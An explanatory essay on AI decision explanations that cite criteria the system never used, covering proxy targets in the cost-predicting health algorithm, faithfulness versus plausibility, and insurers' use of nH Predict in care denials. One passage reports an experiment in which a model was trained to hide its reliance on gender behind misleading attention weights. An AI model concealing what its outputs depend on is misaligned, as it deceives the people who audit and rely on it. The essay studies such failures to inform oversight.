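# Explanations of AI decisions that cite criteria the system never used

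## What does it mean for an explanation to cite a criterion the system never used?

A predictive AI system calculates a score from information about a person, and an organisation uses that score to make a decision, such as whether to grant a loan or offer a patient extra nursing care. The person affected and the staff who act on the score often want to know the reason for the decision. They usually get one, which may come from the company that sells the system, an insurer's letter, an outside critic, a second program that analyses the first, or the system itself if it can write. That reason may sound sensible and fit the decision but still cite a criterion the system never used.

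To say when that has happened, one has to know how such a system gets from information to decision.

### How a score becomes a decision

A feature is a piece of information that goes into the system, such as a patient's age or the total of last year's medical bills. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers that combines the features into a score. During training, software runs the model on past cases and adjusts those numbers until the scores come as close as possible to some recorded quantity, such as what each patient's care cost in the following year. That quantity is the objective, and it determines what the score estimates. A model trained to predict spending produces an estimate of spending, whatever the vendor calls the score. Finally, a rule of use determines what happens with the score. The rule is usually a threshold, and only patients who score above it get the extra care.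 Managers choose the threshold, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the model.

The objective often differs from the thing people care about because nobody has recorded that thing. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations, points out that no dataset has a variable called "future health needs", though many contain healthcare costs. Finance datasets hold income but not creditworthiness, and criminal justice datasets hold arrests and convictions but not criminality. Measurable stand-ins like these are called proxies. The guide distinguishes an algorithm's "ideal target", what it should predict, from its "actual target", the variable it does predict.

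Users often cannot check any of this themselves. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Users of a black box depend on post-hoc explanations, which are accounts that a person or a process other than the one that made the decision produces afterward. A post-hoc explanation can be a sentence in a letter, but researchers have also built more formal kinds. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its share in the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes getting these numbers by deleting or masking a piece of the input and measuring how much the output changes. Shapley methods instead estimate what each piece adds across many combinations of the others.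 A surrogate model is a simple model that a researcher fits to the black box's outputs and uses to explain it. The tool LIME, for example, fits a small equation to the black box's behaviour around a single case, and the equation holds only for cases close to that one.

### Three places where a criterion can be missing

Suppose a hospital wants to give extra nursing help to its neediest patients, and it buys a model that scores patients by their expected medical spending next year. Patient A has five chronic conditions and expected spending of 4,000 dollars, perhaps because A lives far from a clinic and goes without care. Patient B has three conditions, no more severe than A's, and expected spending of 9,000 dollars. The model ranks B first, and the vendor tells the staff that B is sicker.

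The objective here doesn't include illness, the criterion the vendor cites, because the score estimates expected dollars. The vendor's statement is also wrong about the patients, since A is sicker than B, but that is a separate error. If B had seven conditions instead of three, "B is sicker" would be true, but "The system ranked B first because she is sicker" would still be false. The model would still have ranked her on expected dollars, which would agree with illness only by luck or, at best, correlation. So a reader cannot rule out this fault by checking that the explanation is right about the person.

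Testing the model's accuracy does not expose the fault either, because the model may predict spending extremely well. Obermeyer and colleagues warn in the playbook that basic performance checks are reassuring only if the actual target matches the ideal one. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) likewise find that bias from a mismeasured proxy is harder to detect than bias from other sources. (The letters in that title stand for two quantities, not the patients here.) The example is simplified from a real case. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial system whose stated goal was to predict health needs but which predicted costs.

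Even a perfectly accurate feature attribution would not correct the vendor's mistake, because the objective does not appear among the features. Suppose an analyst works out that last year's bills contributed 6,000 dollars to B's score, two hospital stays 2,000 and her age 1,000. All of that can be correct, but if the screen shows the score only as a "risk" of 92 out of 100, the analyst will take the list of bills and hospital stays for a list of signs of illness. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue more generally that to learn why a model has the rules it has, one needs an explanation of how people developed it as well as an explanation of the model. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, raise the related worry that post-hoc accounts simplify black boxes and may mislead the public about a model's normative features,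 those that bear on whether its decisions are right.

A criterion can also be missing from the features. Say the hospital's model receives ages, bills and counts of visits, but no diagnoses. B reads in a leaflet that she came first because of her diabetes. She does have diabetes, but the model never received that information. A lender makes the same error if it tells an applicant that poor credit history led to the rejection when its model never used credit history.

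A system may never have used a criterion because its developers did not supply the feature, or because they supplied it and training gave it no weight. In the second case, anyone who checks the list of inputs will find the feature there and wrongly conclude that the system used it. The same mistake is possible with information inside a model, since a model can hold information without using it. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of explanation methods for language software, cites evidence that language models register grammatical properties such as tense even when these are irrelevant to the task.

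The hard cases involve correlation. It seems best to say that the model did not use B's diabetes, even though diabetes raises medical bills and bills raise the score, because her score would have been the same if she had had the same bills and visits without diabetes. It is still true that her diabetes raised her bills and the bills raised her score, and that explanation is more informative than the leaflet. Disputes about whether a model "uses" race often arise from this ambiguity, since a model may contain no variable for race and yet depend heavily on features correlated with it.

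Users can be wrong about which features a system uses. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that estimates the chance of a new arrest, and US courts use it in bail and parole decisions. According to Rudin, it does not depend on the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but she thinks many of them may not know this. A judge who didn't know could tell a defendant in good faith that his score reflected the seriousness of the charge, and would be citing a criterion the model does not use.

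Finally, the criterion can be missing from the rule of use. The hospital's nursing programme has one free place, so the manager sets the cut-off at 8,000 dollars, which exactly one patient clears. A receives a letter saying that she does not meet the clinical criteria. No clinical criterion determined the cut-off. If the hospital had hired another nurse, the manager would have lowered it and A would have got in with the same five conditions and the same score. Percentile cut-offs work like this. The health system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied automatically selected patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, so whether a patient qualified depended partly on how everyone else had scored.

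A program that analyses only the model will never find this fault, because the fault lies outside the model. The program could explain A's score perfectly and the letter would still be wrong. To find the fault, someone would have to ask the manager or read the minutes of the meeting at which the hospital set the number.

### What faithfulness is, and what it is not

Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it states what the decision actually depended on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The vendor's remark about patient B is plausible, since expensive patients are generally ill, but it is not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg ask the reader to imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation,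 and who believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for that judge. This seems right, because an odd explanation might at least have made the judge suspicious.

Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to separate the two qualities. A printout of every number inside a model would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody could follow it. Asking people which features they would have relied on, then presenting their answer as the model's, would produce an explanation that convinced them completely but had nothing to do with the model. So no one can tell whether an explanation is faithful from how it reads. If a tool reports that a program classified a film review as favourable because of the words "the" and "a", either the tool is wrong or the program really did rely on those words, and the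 strangeness of the report does not show which.

Evidence that people make better decisions with an explanation doesn't show that the explanation is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible and distrust it when they did not. Their decisions would improve even though every highlight would be a false claim about what mattered to the model.

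The same paper argues that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model loses something and would fail a strict standard, so the paper proposes asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. That is reasonable for explanations that simplify a complicated calculation, but it does little to justify the leaflet about diabetes, whose only stated reason had no influence on the score. Such an explanation should rank lowest on any scale of faithfulness, though researchers have not yet agreed on how to build one.

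Fidelity is a narrower idea and easier to measure. It is the share of cases in which an explanation, run as a model itself, gives the same output as the original system. Suppose the rule "select anyone with more than six prescriptions" gives the same result as a hospital's system for 95 of every 100 patients. The rule has 95 per cent fidelity, but if the system never received prescription data, the rule is still unfaithful because it cites a feature that played no part. As Rudin points out, a surrogate model that performs almost identically to a black box might use completely different features. The research literature uses these terms loosely. Lyu and colleagues give fidelity as another name for faithfulness, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that other authors do the same.

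### Explaining a decision and justifying it

A decision can be right for reasons that had nothing to do with how anyone reached it. Justifying a decision means giving good grounds for it, while explaining it, as the term is used here, means saying what produced it. Zerilli observes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainable AI aims to help people assess whether an automated decision is justified. This may help explain why the two are easily confused, since if people want explanations mainly to judge decisions, it is tempting to give them the judgement directly.

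Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, think that in medicine it is often better to give patients a justification the system never used than a faithful explanation of its output. They imagine a patient, Hal, for whom a black box recommends palliative care over chemotherapy. LIME shows that the model gave great weight to the fact that Hal plays badminton, which was correlated in the training data with palliative care being the better choice. This explanation is faithful but of no use to Hal, and it may well lead him to reject the recommendation. Yet palliative care does suit him, since chemotherapy would gain him little time and cause him a good deal of suffering. They think Hal needs a sound line of reasoning from his own values to the treatment, whether or not the algorithm followed it. They propose a second program to supply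 such reasoning, which a doctor would check against the medical facts and the patient could accept or reject.

The argument is persuasive for Hal, because he makes the final choice and can base it on the reasons he is given. It is weaker for whoever is responsible for the model. They need to know that the model will keep giving weight to badminton, because it will eventually assess a player for whom chemotherapy is the better course, and a good justification in Hal's case would hide the problem. The argument is also weaker for Patient A, who cannot weigh the reasons and decide for herself because the hospital has already refused her. To contest the refusal, she must know what produced it.

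Muralidharan and colleagues describe a bird-identification system in which one program names the species and another writes a sentence about the features that mark the bird as, say, a Western Grebe. There is no reason to think the first program relied on those features. The sentence may still give excellent grounds for calling the bird a grebe, and it becomes a false explanation only when someone presents or reads it as an account of what the first program did.

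### False, incomplete and dishonest reasons

An explanation can omit factors and still be true. "B ranked first partly because of two hospital stays" is true even though it omits her bills and her age. Every usable explanation omits something. Lyu and colleagues list completeness, which means covering all the relevant factors, as a principle distinct from faithfulness. They also list minimality, which means citing as few factors as possible, so no explanation can be both fully complete and fully minimal.

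Leaving out criteria can still make an explanation false, depending on what the explanation claims to include. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) discusses explanations that highlight the features someone deems most relevant and withhold the rest. US credit law requires one such explanation, the adverse action notice, in which a lender states the principal reasons for turning an applicant down. If a lender lists a feature that moved the score by one point and leaves out another that moved it by forty, every item on the list had some influence, but the claim that these were the principal reasons is false.

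A false reason does not show that the person giving it meant to deceive. The playbook by Obermeyer and colleagues describes an imagined audit, modelled on their own work, in which the head of a hospital team calls a tool a "risk engine". Asked which variable it predicts, the team leader is confused by the question and answers that it predicts risk. The auditor eventually learns from the developer's promotional materials that the tool predicts healthcare costs over the next year. Nobody in the story has lied. The word "risk" caused much of the misunderstanding, since a model that predicts costs does predict a financial risk, but people who work in a hospital will naturally think of a medical one.

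Deliberate deception is also possible. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to put very little attention weight on the words "he" and "she" while still relying on gender for its predictions. Attention weights are internal numbers that people often read as a sign of what a model found important, so anyone who inspected them would have thought the model free of bias. The experiment is not evidence that any vendor has done this. Comparing an explanation with the system it describes cannot show whether the speaker meant to deceive, because "B is sicker" is equally false from a vendor who knows about the spending objective and from a nurse who has never heard of it. Showing deceit would require evidence of what the speaker knew at the time, such as design documents or emails.

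## What went wrong when a system that predicted cost was said to measure patients' needs?

Most commercial algorithms are proprietary, so outsiders can seldom compare what people believe about an algorithm with what its developer trained it to do. Obermeyer and colleagues made this comparison in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, their 2019 study of the cost-predicting system mentioned earlier. Their data, from a large academic hospital, included the algorithm's inputs, scores and training target, as well as records of what later happened to the patients.

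### What the hospital wanted and what the algorithm predicted

The hospital ran a care management programme for patients with complex health needs. Such programmes provide dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help with coordinating treatment. They are expensive, so health systems use software to decide whom to offer them to. Ideally the software would find the patients who would benefit most. Because that is hard to predict, health systems look for the patients with the greatest needs and assume that they will benefit most. The algorithm's stated goal was therefore to predict complex health needs. Obermeyer and colleagues give that goal in their own words and quote no sales material, so their article does not establish what salespeople told hospitals.

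The algorithm received a year of insurance claims, which covered age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. The developer had trained it to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It also referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who saw further information about each patient and considered whether the programme would help.

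Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score, using a main sample of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Chronic conditions are counted only if a doctor has diagnosed them, so the researchers also compared laboratory results and vital signs. At a given score, Black patients had systolic blood pressure 5.7 points higher and HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier clinical studies, the researchers estimated that gaps of this size imply differences in death rates of 7.6 per cent for blood pressure and 30 per cent for HbA1c.

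Someone who checked only the selected patients would probably have noticed nothing wrong. Patients of both races at the cut-off were much sicker than the sample averages of 1.9 active conditions for Black patients and 1.2 for White patients. "We chose her because her needs are high" would have sounded right about nearly all the selected patients. The people harmed were sicker patients just below the cut-off, who may never have learned that they were passed over because of a score.

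To estimate the size of that harm, the researchers simulated a programme without the gap. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used the patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no algorithm could know beforehand, so this figure shouldn't be read as a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve.

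### Why accurate predictions of cost misjudged illness

A score is calibrated across two groups, for some quantity, if people with the same score turn out to have the same average amount of that quantity whichever group they belong to. In symbols, with R for the score and Y for the quantity, the average of Y given R is the same for Black and White patients:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

The definition doesn't specify Y, and the answer for this algorithm depended on which outcome was chosen. The score did well when Y was cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5 per cent the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But the chronic conditions and blood tests showed that the score did badly when Y was illness.

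Both results can hold because spending reflects the care people received, and Black patients received less care than white patients for the same illness. Their costs were 1,801 dollars lower per year when the number of chronic conditions was held constant, and 1,144 dollars lower when the specific conditions were. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but insured patients can still have trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

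A simplified calculation shows how this produces the gap. Suppose each chronic condition adds 3,000 dollars to a White patient's yearly spending, and a Black patient with the same conditions spends 1,800 dollars less in total. A White patient with three conditions then spends 9,000 dollars, and a Black patient with three spends 7,200. Black patients reach 9,000 dollars only at an average of 3.6 conditions. An algorithm that predicted every cost perfectly would give both groups the same score at 9,000 dollars, although the Black patients were sicker. More accurate predictions would not close the gap, because it is in the costs themselves. Leaving race out of the inputs, as the developer had done, did not help either, presumably because past bills and visits already reflected the lower spending.

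Averages also hid the problem. Black patients in the sample had more illness than White patients, so their care cost more on average, $8,442 a year against $7,540. Their average score was also slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th. An auditor who compared only average scores might have concluded that the algorithm slightly favoured Black patients.

### What happened when the target changed

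If the choice of target caused the gap, training on a different target should shrink it, with everything else unchanged. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by building three new predictors in the same way, all without race. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the year. They trained each on a random two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. For each predictor, they measured what share of all costs, avoidable costs and active conditions came from patients at or above the 97th percentile.

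| Training target | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three predictors performed fairly similarly on every outcome, yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first and the last. Because the experiment changed little besides the target, this is the study's best evidence that the target was responsible. The 26.7 per cent is also a more realistic estimate of what retraining could do than the simulated 46.5 per cent, at least with these data.

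The researchers contacted the developer only after finishing their analysis. The developer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. They then worked together to keep the model's inputs and training process but replace future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions.

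That experiment does not show that the product changed. The researchers hoped to include the improvements in a later version. According to a press report that the blog Awesome Capital (2019) reposted that November, the company had not said whether it would adopt them.

### Was cost a reasonable thing to predict?

There are fair reasons to predict cost. Sick people cost more on average, and Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost is an efficient summary of a person's health needs, available in many datasets and usable without cleaning. Predicting cost was also common in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Hospitals and government agencies built similar tools. Care management programmes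 also exist partly to save money, so a hospital might well want to know which patients will be expensive.

The experiment partly supports this defence. The predictor trained on total cost was the best of the three at finding total cost, so a hospital interested only in its overall bill would lose something by switching. But these programmes mainly prevent sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. The relevant column of the table is therefore avoidable cost, where the total-cost predictor captured 18.7 per cent, the illness predictor captured 18.2 per cent, and the predictor trained on avoidable cost beat both. Total cost was a defensible first choice, but it turned out not to be the best one even on largely financial grounds.

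The defence also concerns a different claim from the one at issue. A hospital may be entitled to choose patients by expected cost, but it would still be wrong to tell them it had chosen them by need. The company's own reply illustrates the difference. The article in *Science* had not named the product, but New York regulators and the press identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), UnitedHealth responded that the research had confirmed the cost model to be "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This is true, and it describes the score better than "health needs" does. Staff who saw that sentence beside the score would have had much less reason to mistake it for a measure of illness.

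UnitedHealth also argued that the score was only one of many pieces of information hospitals should use to choose patients, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. Fierce Healthcare reported this in *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, where an industry analyst, Cynthia Burghard, asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how one medical centre had used it. The question is reasonable, since a score that misleads on its own might do little damage if doctors corrected it.

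Doctors at the hospital in the study corrected the score very little. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated enrolling patients at random within each percentile of the score, at the same rates as the real programme, and the share was 18.3 per cent. Chance could easily explain the difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each percentile would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent. Doctors elsewhere may do better, and enrolment also depended on administrative rules that the simulations left out. But the result makes it hard to rely on human review as a remedy, particularly if reviewers think the score already measures what they are supposed to check.

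The regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, asking it to either show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. They alleged that the results were unlawful in New York. The study drew no legal conclusion.

### Why a list of features would not have revealed the target

Obermeyer and colleagues studied predictions and did not test any explanations of them, but their results suggest how a correct feature attribution could have misled the hospital's staff. Unlike the model in the earlier example of patients A and B, this algorithm received diagnoses. That makes the misunderstanding more likely, because an accurate list of what raised a score could consist largely of illnesses.

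A simple model of this kind might predict next year's spending as 2,000 dollars, plus 8,000 if the patient has heart failure, plus half of last year's bills. One patient has heart failure and bills of 20,000 dollars, so the model predicts 20,000. A second patient's heart failure is just as severe, but she missed most of her appointments and her bills came to 4,000, so the model predicts 12,000. A feature attribution would correctly report for both patients that heart failure added 8,000 dollars to the score. A nurse who sees "heart failure" at the top of the second patient's list, next to a middling score, will naturally conclude that her case is fairly mild. But the score predicts her spending, and it is lower than the first patient's only because her past bills were lower.

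As with patient B's score, the attribution doesn't show what the system was trained to predict. The analyst has to learn from the developer or the training records whether the 8,000 are dollars, days in hospital or points on a scale of illness.

Comparing attributions from different models might not help much either. A model trained to predict chronic conditions would probably also give heart failure a large weight, so the same diagnosis could top both models' lists. In the study's experiment, the three models' predictions were highly correlated even though the models selected groups with very different proportions of Black patients. A nurse who saw lists from the cost model and the illness model might be unable to tell them apart.

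Sometimes the attribution would mislead staff about whether a feature indicates more or less need. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, studied algorithms that predict a proxy, such as arrest in place of criminal behaviour. They showed that, after accounting for the other features, a feature can be associated with a higher value of the proxy and a lower value of the true outcome, or the reverse. They argue that developers should leave such a feature out even though it improves prediction of the proxy. In a hospital, a record of few specialist visits might be such a feature. It would lower predicted spending, and an attribution would correctly list it as a reason for a low score. The staff would read it as a sign of good health, even though for some patients it would mean that nobody was treating them.

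A small change of wording would remove much of the ambiguity. If the explanation read "heart failure raised the spending we expect next year" instead of "heart failure raised her risk," the nurse would know what the number stands for. This requires someone to find out what the developer trained the model to predict, but it does not require a better attribution method.

Brookings has argued that regulators can audit an algorithm without examining its inner workings, by comparing its scores with the outcome it ought to predict. The 2019 study did essentially this when it compared scores with patients' chronic conditions. The researchers could then explain the mismatch they found because they knew the algorithm was trained to predict cost.

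### Audits and changes of target in 2025 and 2026

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, studied the same three targets with a different method. They estimated how much data a learning program would need to represent the records of Black and White patients, and treated a difference between the estimates as a sign that a target meant different things for the two groups. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 among patients labelled high-risk by total cost, but there was no clear difference when chronic conditions defined high risk. This agrees with the 2019 result, though the method measures how alike the groups' records are and does not directly measure whether patients' needs are met.

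Some systems have good reason to keep spending as the target. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, uses predicted spending to set payments to private health plans. But past spending still reflects unequal care. In *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) tested adjustments to the payment formula on data from 4.4 million beneficiaries. Two of their methods reached the spending levels they had defined as fair for minority racial and ethnic groups without worsening the payment system's overall fit.

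Predicting something other than cost does not guarantee equal treatment. At UC Davis Health in California, care managers use a model that predicts whether a patient will be hospitalised or visit an emergency department within 12 months. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of the model on the records of 114,311 patients. The model's probabilities were too high for everyone because of how the team had balanced the training data. But among patients with the same predicted probability, Black and Hispanic patients were hospitalised more often than White patients, and people from the least healthy neighbourhoods more often than those from the healthiest.

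The UC Davis model predicted its own target, hospital visits, unevenly across groups, whereas the earlier algorithm, in the 2019 case, predicted cost about equally well for both races but not health. The UC Davis audit did not try to determine whether hospital visits are a good stand-in for need. The health system had chosen that outcome in advance because it wanted to reduce unplanned hospital stays and emergency visits. A care manager who told a patient that the model showed she had a special need for help would still be overstating what it predicts.

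These programmes began with the assumption that the neediest patients benefit most, which the most recent change of target calls into question. A comatose patient on a ventilator has very high needs, but a nurse who telephones to arrange appointments can do little for him. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) studied clinics in Washington State that served people on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. All the clinics had ranked patients by their predicted risk of emergency visits and hospital stays. One group then switched to ranking the same high-risk patients by how much the programme was expected to reduce those visits.

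The top thirds of the two rankings had only 20.4 per cent of their patients in common. Doctors who reviewed the lists found that the new one favoured people with fewer illnesses and more recent diagnoses, who often had trouble getting their medicines covered or had stopped taking them. The clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patients per month than the 187.5 that would otherwise have been expected.

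A reduction of nearly half is surprisingly large for a programme that engaged only about three in ten of the patients. The health system and Waymark, the company that provided the care, chose which clinics would switch, and did not choose at random. All but one of the researchers work for Waymark, which may profit from the new algorithm. A randomised trial is therefore needed to confirm the effect on visits. The small overlap between the lists is less doubtful, because it comes from applying two rankings to the same people.

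That overlap affects what anyone can tell the patients. The researchers kept outreach staff from knowing which ranking had produced their monthly lists. This made sense for comparing the two methods, but it meant that a worker who phoned a patient could not have known whether the software had picked that patient because she was likely to end up in hospital or because the call was likely to help.

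## Do insurers' denial letters state what led to the denial?

When an insurer stops paying for a nursing home stay, it sends the patient a letter giving a reason, such as that she no longer needs that level of care. Patients and reporters have accused several American insurers of actually stopping payment because software had predicted the patient would be ready to leave by then. The insurers deny this, and no court has decided who is right. The public record is mostly allegations and denials, with a few important admissions.

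### How an estimate of days can lead to a letter

The best-documented dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans. In these plans, private insurers provide Medicare benefits under contract with the US government. UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth in 2020, and other insurers use its services too.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the tool's outputs, which include how many days a patient is likely to spend in a skilled nursing facility, how much physical function she may regain there, and what help she will need afterward. Patients suing the company allege in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar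 patients in a database of six million. UnitedHealth denies the paragraph containing this description but agrees that the tool relies on past experience.

How long past patients stayed is a poor measure of how much care they needed. *Denied by AI* (2023), from the health news site STAT, reports that for decades nursing homes made large profits by keeping patients as long as possible. Other patients presumably left early because their insurance stopped paying. An estimate based on such stays could correctly predict how long people usually stay but still be wrong about how long they should, much as the cost-prediction algorithm was accurate about spending but not illness. Michelle Mello, who co-wrote a Stanford study of insurers' AI, warns in a KFF Health News video by Norman and Tahir that AI trained on a bad human system could replicate it or make it worse.

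Medicare covers a stay only if, among other things, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can in practice get it only as an inpatient. The predicted length of stay is not one of the criteria. According to UnitedHealth Group, a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, periodically collects the patient's records and checks whether the stay still qualifies. The coordinator can approve more days but cannot refuse them. Doubtful cases go to a medical director, a physician, who alone can end coverage. About 1,500 coordinators and 122 medical directors do this work.

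The company admits that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates of these reviews, but says the coordinators are responsible for the schedule and use their clinical judgment. Even if everything else the company says is true, the tool can still affect when payment ends. Suppose two patients both stop needing daily skilled care on day 12. The tool estimates 14 days for one and 21 for the other, and their coordinators schedule reviews accordingly. A doctor examines each file without looking at the estimate and correctly ends coverage. Both letters give the doctor's actual reason, but neither mentions that the first patient lost payment a week earlier than the second because of the software.

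The known wording of these notices is general. UnitedHealth Group admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that one plaintiff, Glennette Kell, received notice in September 2023 that she no longer met the guidelines for a continued stay. Amanda Ford, who arranges rehabilitation for patients leaving a Massachusetts hospital, told STAT that insurers always answer that the patient can manage with a lower level of care, and call the details proprietary. The plaintiffs allege that naviHealth staff also refuse requests for nH Predict reports, saying they are proprietary. UnitedHealth denies this.

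### The case of Frances Walter

Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin who lived alone, entered a nursing home in 2019 with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to common painkillers. nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth to manage nursing home care and stopped paying on day 17. STAT obtained records showing that her pain was still at the top of the scale and that she could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. She spent her savings and enrolled in Medicaid to continue her treatment. More than a year later, a federal judge found the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that she was owed thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of care.

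The records also contain a note that a naviHealth medical director wrote two days before the denial. The director cited the 16.6-day estimate in concluding that Walter had recovered too much to meet Medicare's criteria. NaviHealth told STAT that it did not use the tool to make coverage determinations. That is hard to reconcile with the note, at least in this case, because the doctor who applied the criteria treated the estimate as relevant to them.

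The note still doesn't prove that the estimate changed the outcome, since the doctor might have reached the same conclusion without it. The match between 16.6 days and day 17 doesn't prove it either, because payments would tend to end near the predicted date if coordinators scheduled their reviews for then. The judge's finding that the decision lacked adequate support doesn't establish what caused it. A letter that told Walter she had recovered would have been wrong about her health, but whether it would also have been wrong about the reason for the denial depends on how much the doctor relied on the estimate.

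### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

The largest test of these accusations is *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which patients and families filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, which campaigns against such denials, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. UnitedHealth admits that it did not cover his care after the denial and that his side appealed.

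The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and overrode the treating doctors' judgment. Citing a second STAT investigation, they also allege that the company set targets for keeping stays within 1 per cent of the length the tool projected, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated. UnitedHealth denies setting such a target or disciplining employees over it. HEALTH CARE un-covered attributes the target to internal naviHealth documents and dates it to 2023, but no court has made a finding about it.

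One per cent of Walter's 16.6 days is about four hours, and insurers pay for nursing home stays by the day, so such a target makes sense only as an average over many patients. A coordinator could then keep one patient longer than predicted if others left sooner. That would leave more room for individual judgment than the allegation suggests, but staff would still have a reason unrelated to the patient for ending a stay, and no denial letter would mention it.

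The plaintiffs originally made seven claims, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith to proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and he ruled that the court could consider whether the company had kept that promise, but he did not decide whether it had.

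The remaining dispute is therefore about whether the company described its decision process truthfully. In line with this, the plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance, because they would have paid less had they known that software would replace the promised review. If a court accepted this argument, even someone whose coverage ended at the right time could have a claim. As an alternative, the plaintiffs seek damages for the breaches themselves.

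The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued by a magistrate judge in March, requires UnitedHealth to produce documents about how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve and whether its designers intended it to replace doctors. The company must also produce records of its AI Review Board and of the savings it expected from buying naviHealth. The judge expressly deferred the question of whether the tool makes coverage determinations.

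Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other members. The parties must finish gathering facts by March 2027 and be ready for trial in December 2027. UnitedHealth continued to deny the central allegations in its answer of September 2026.

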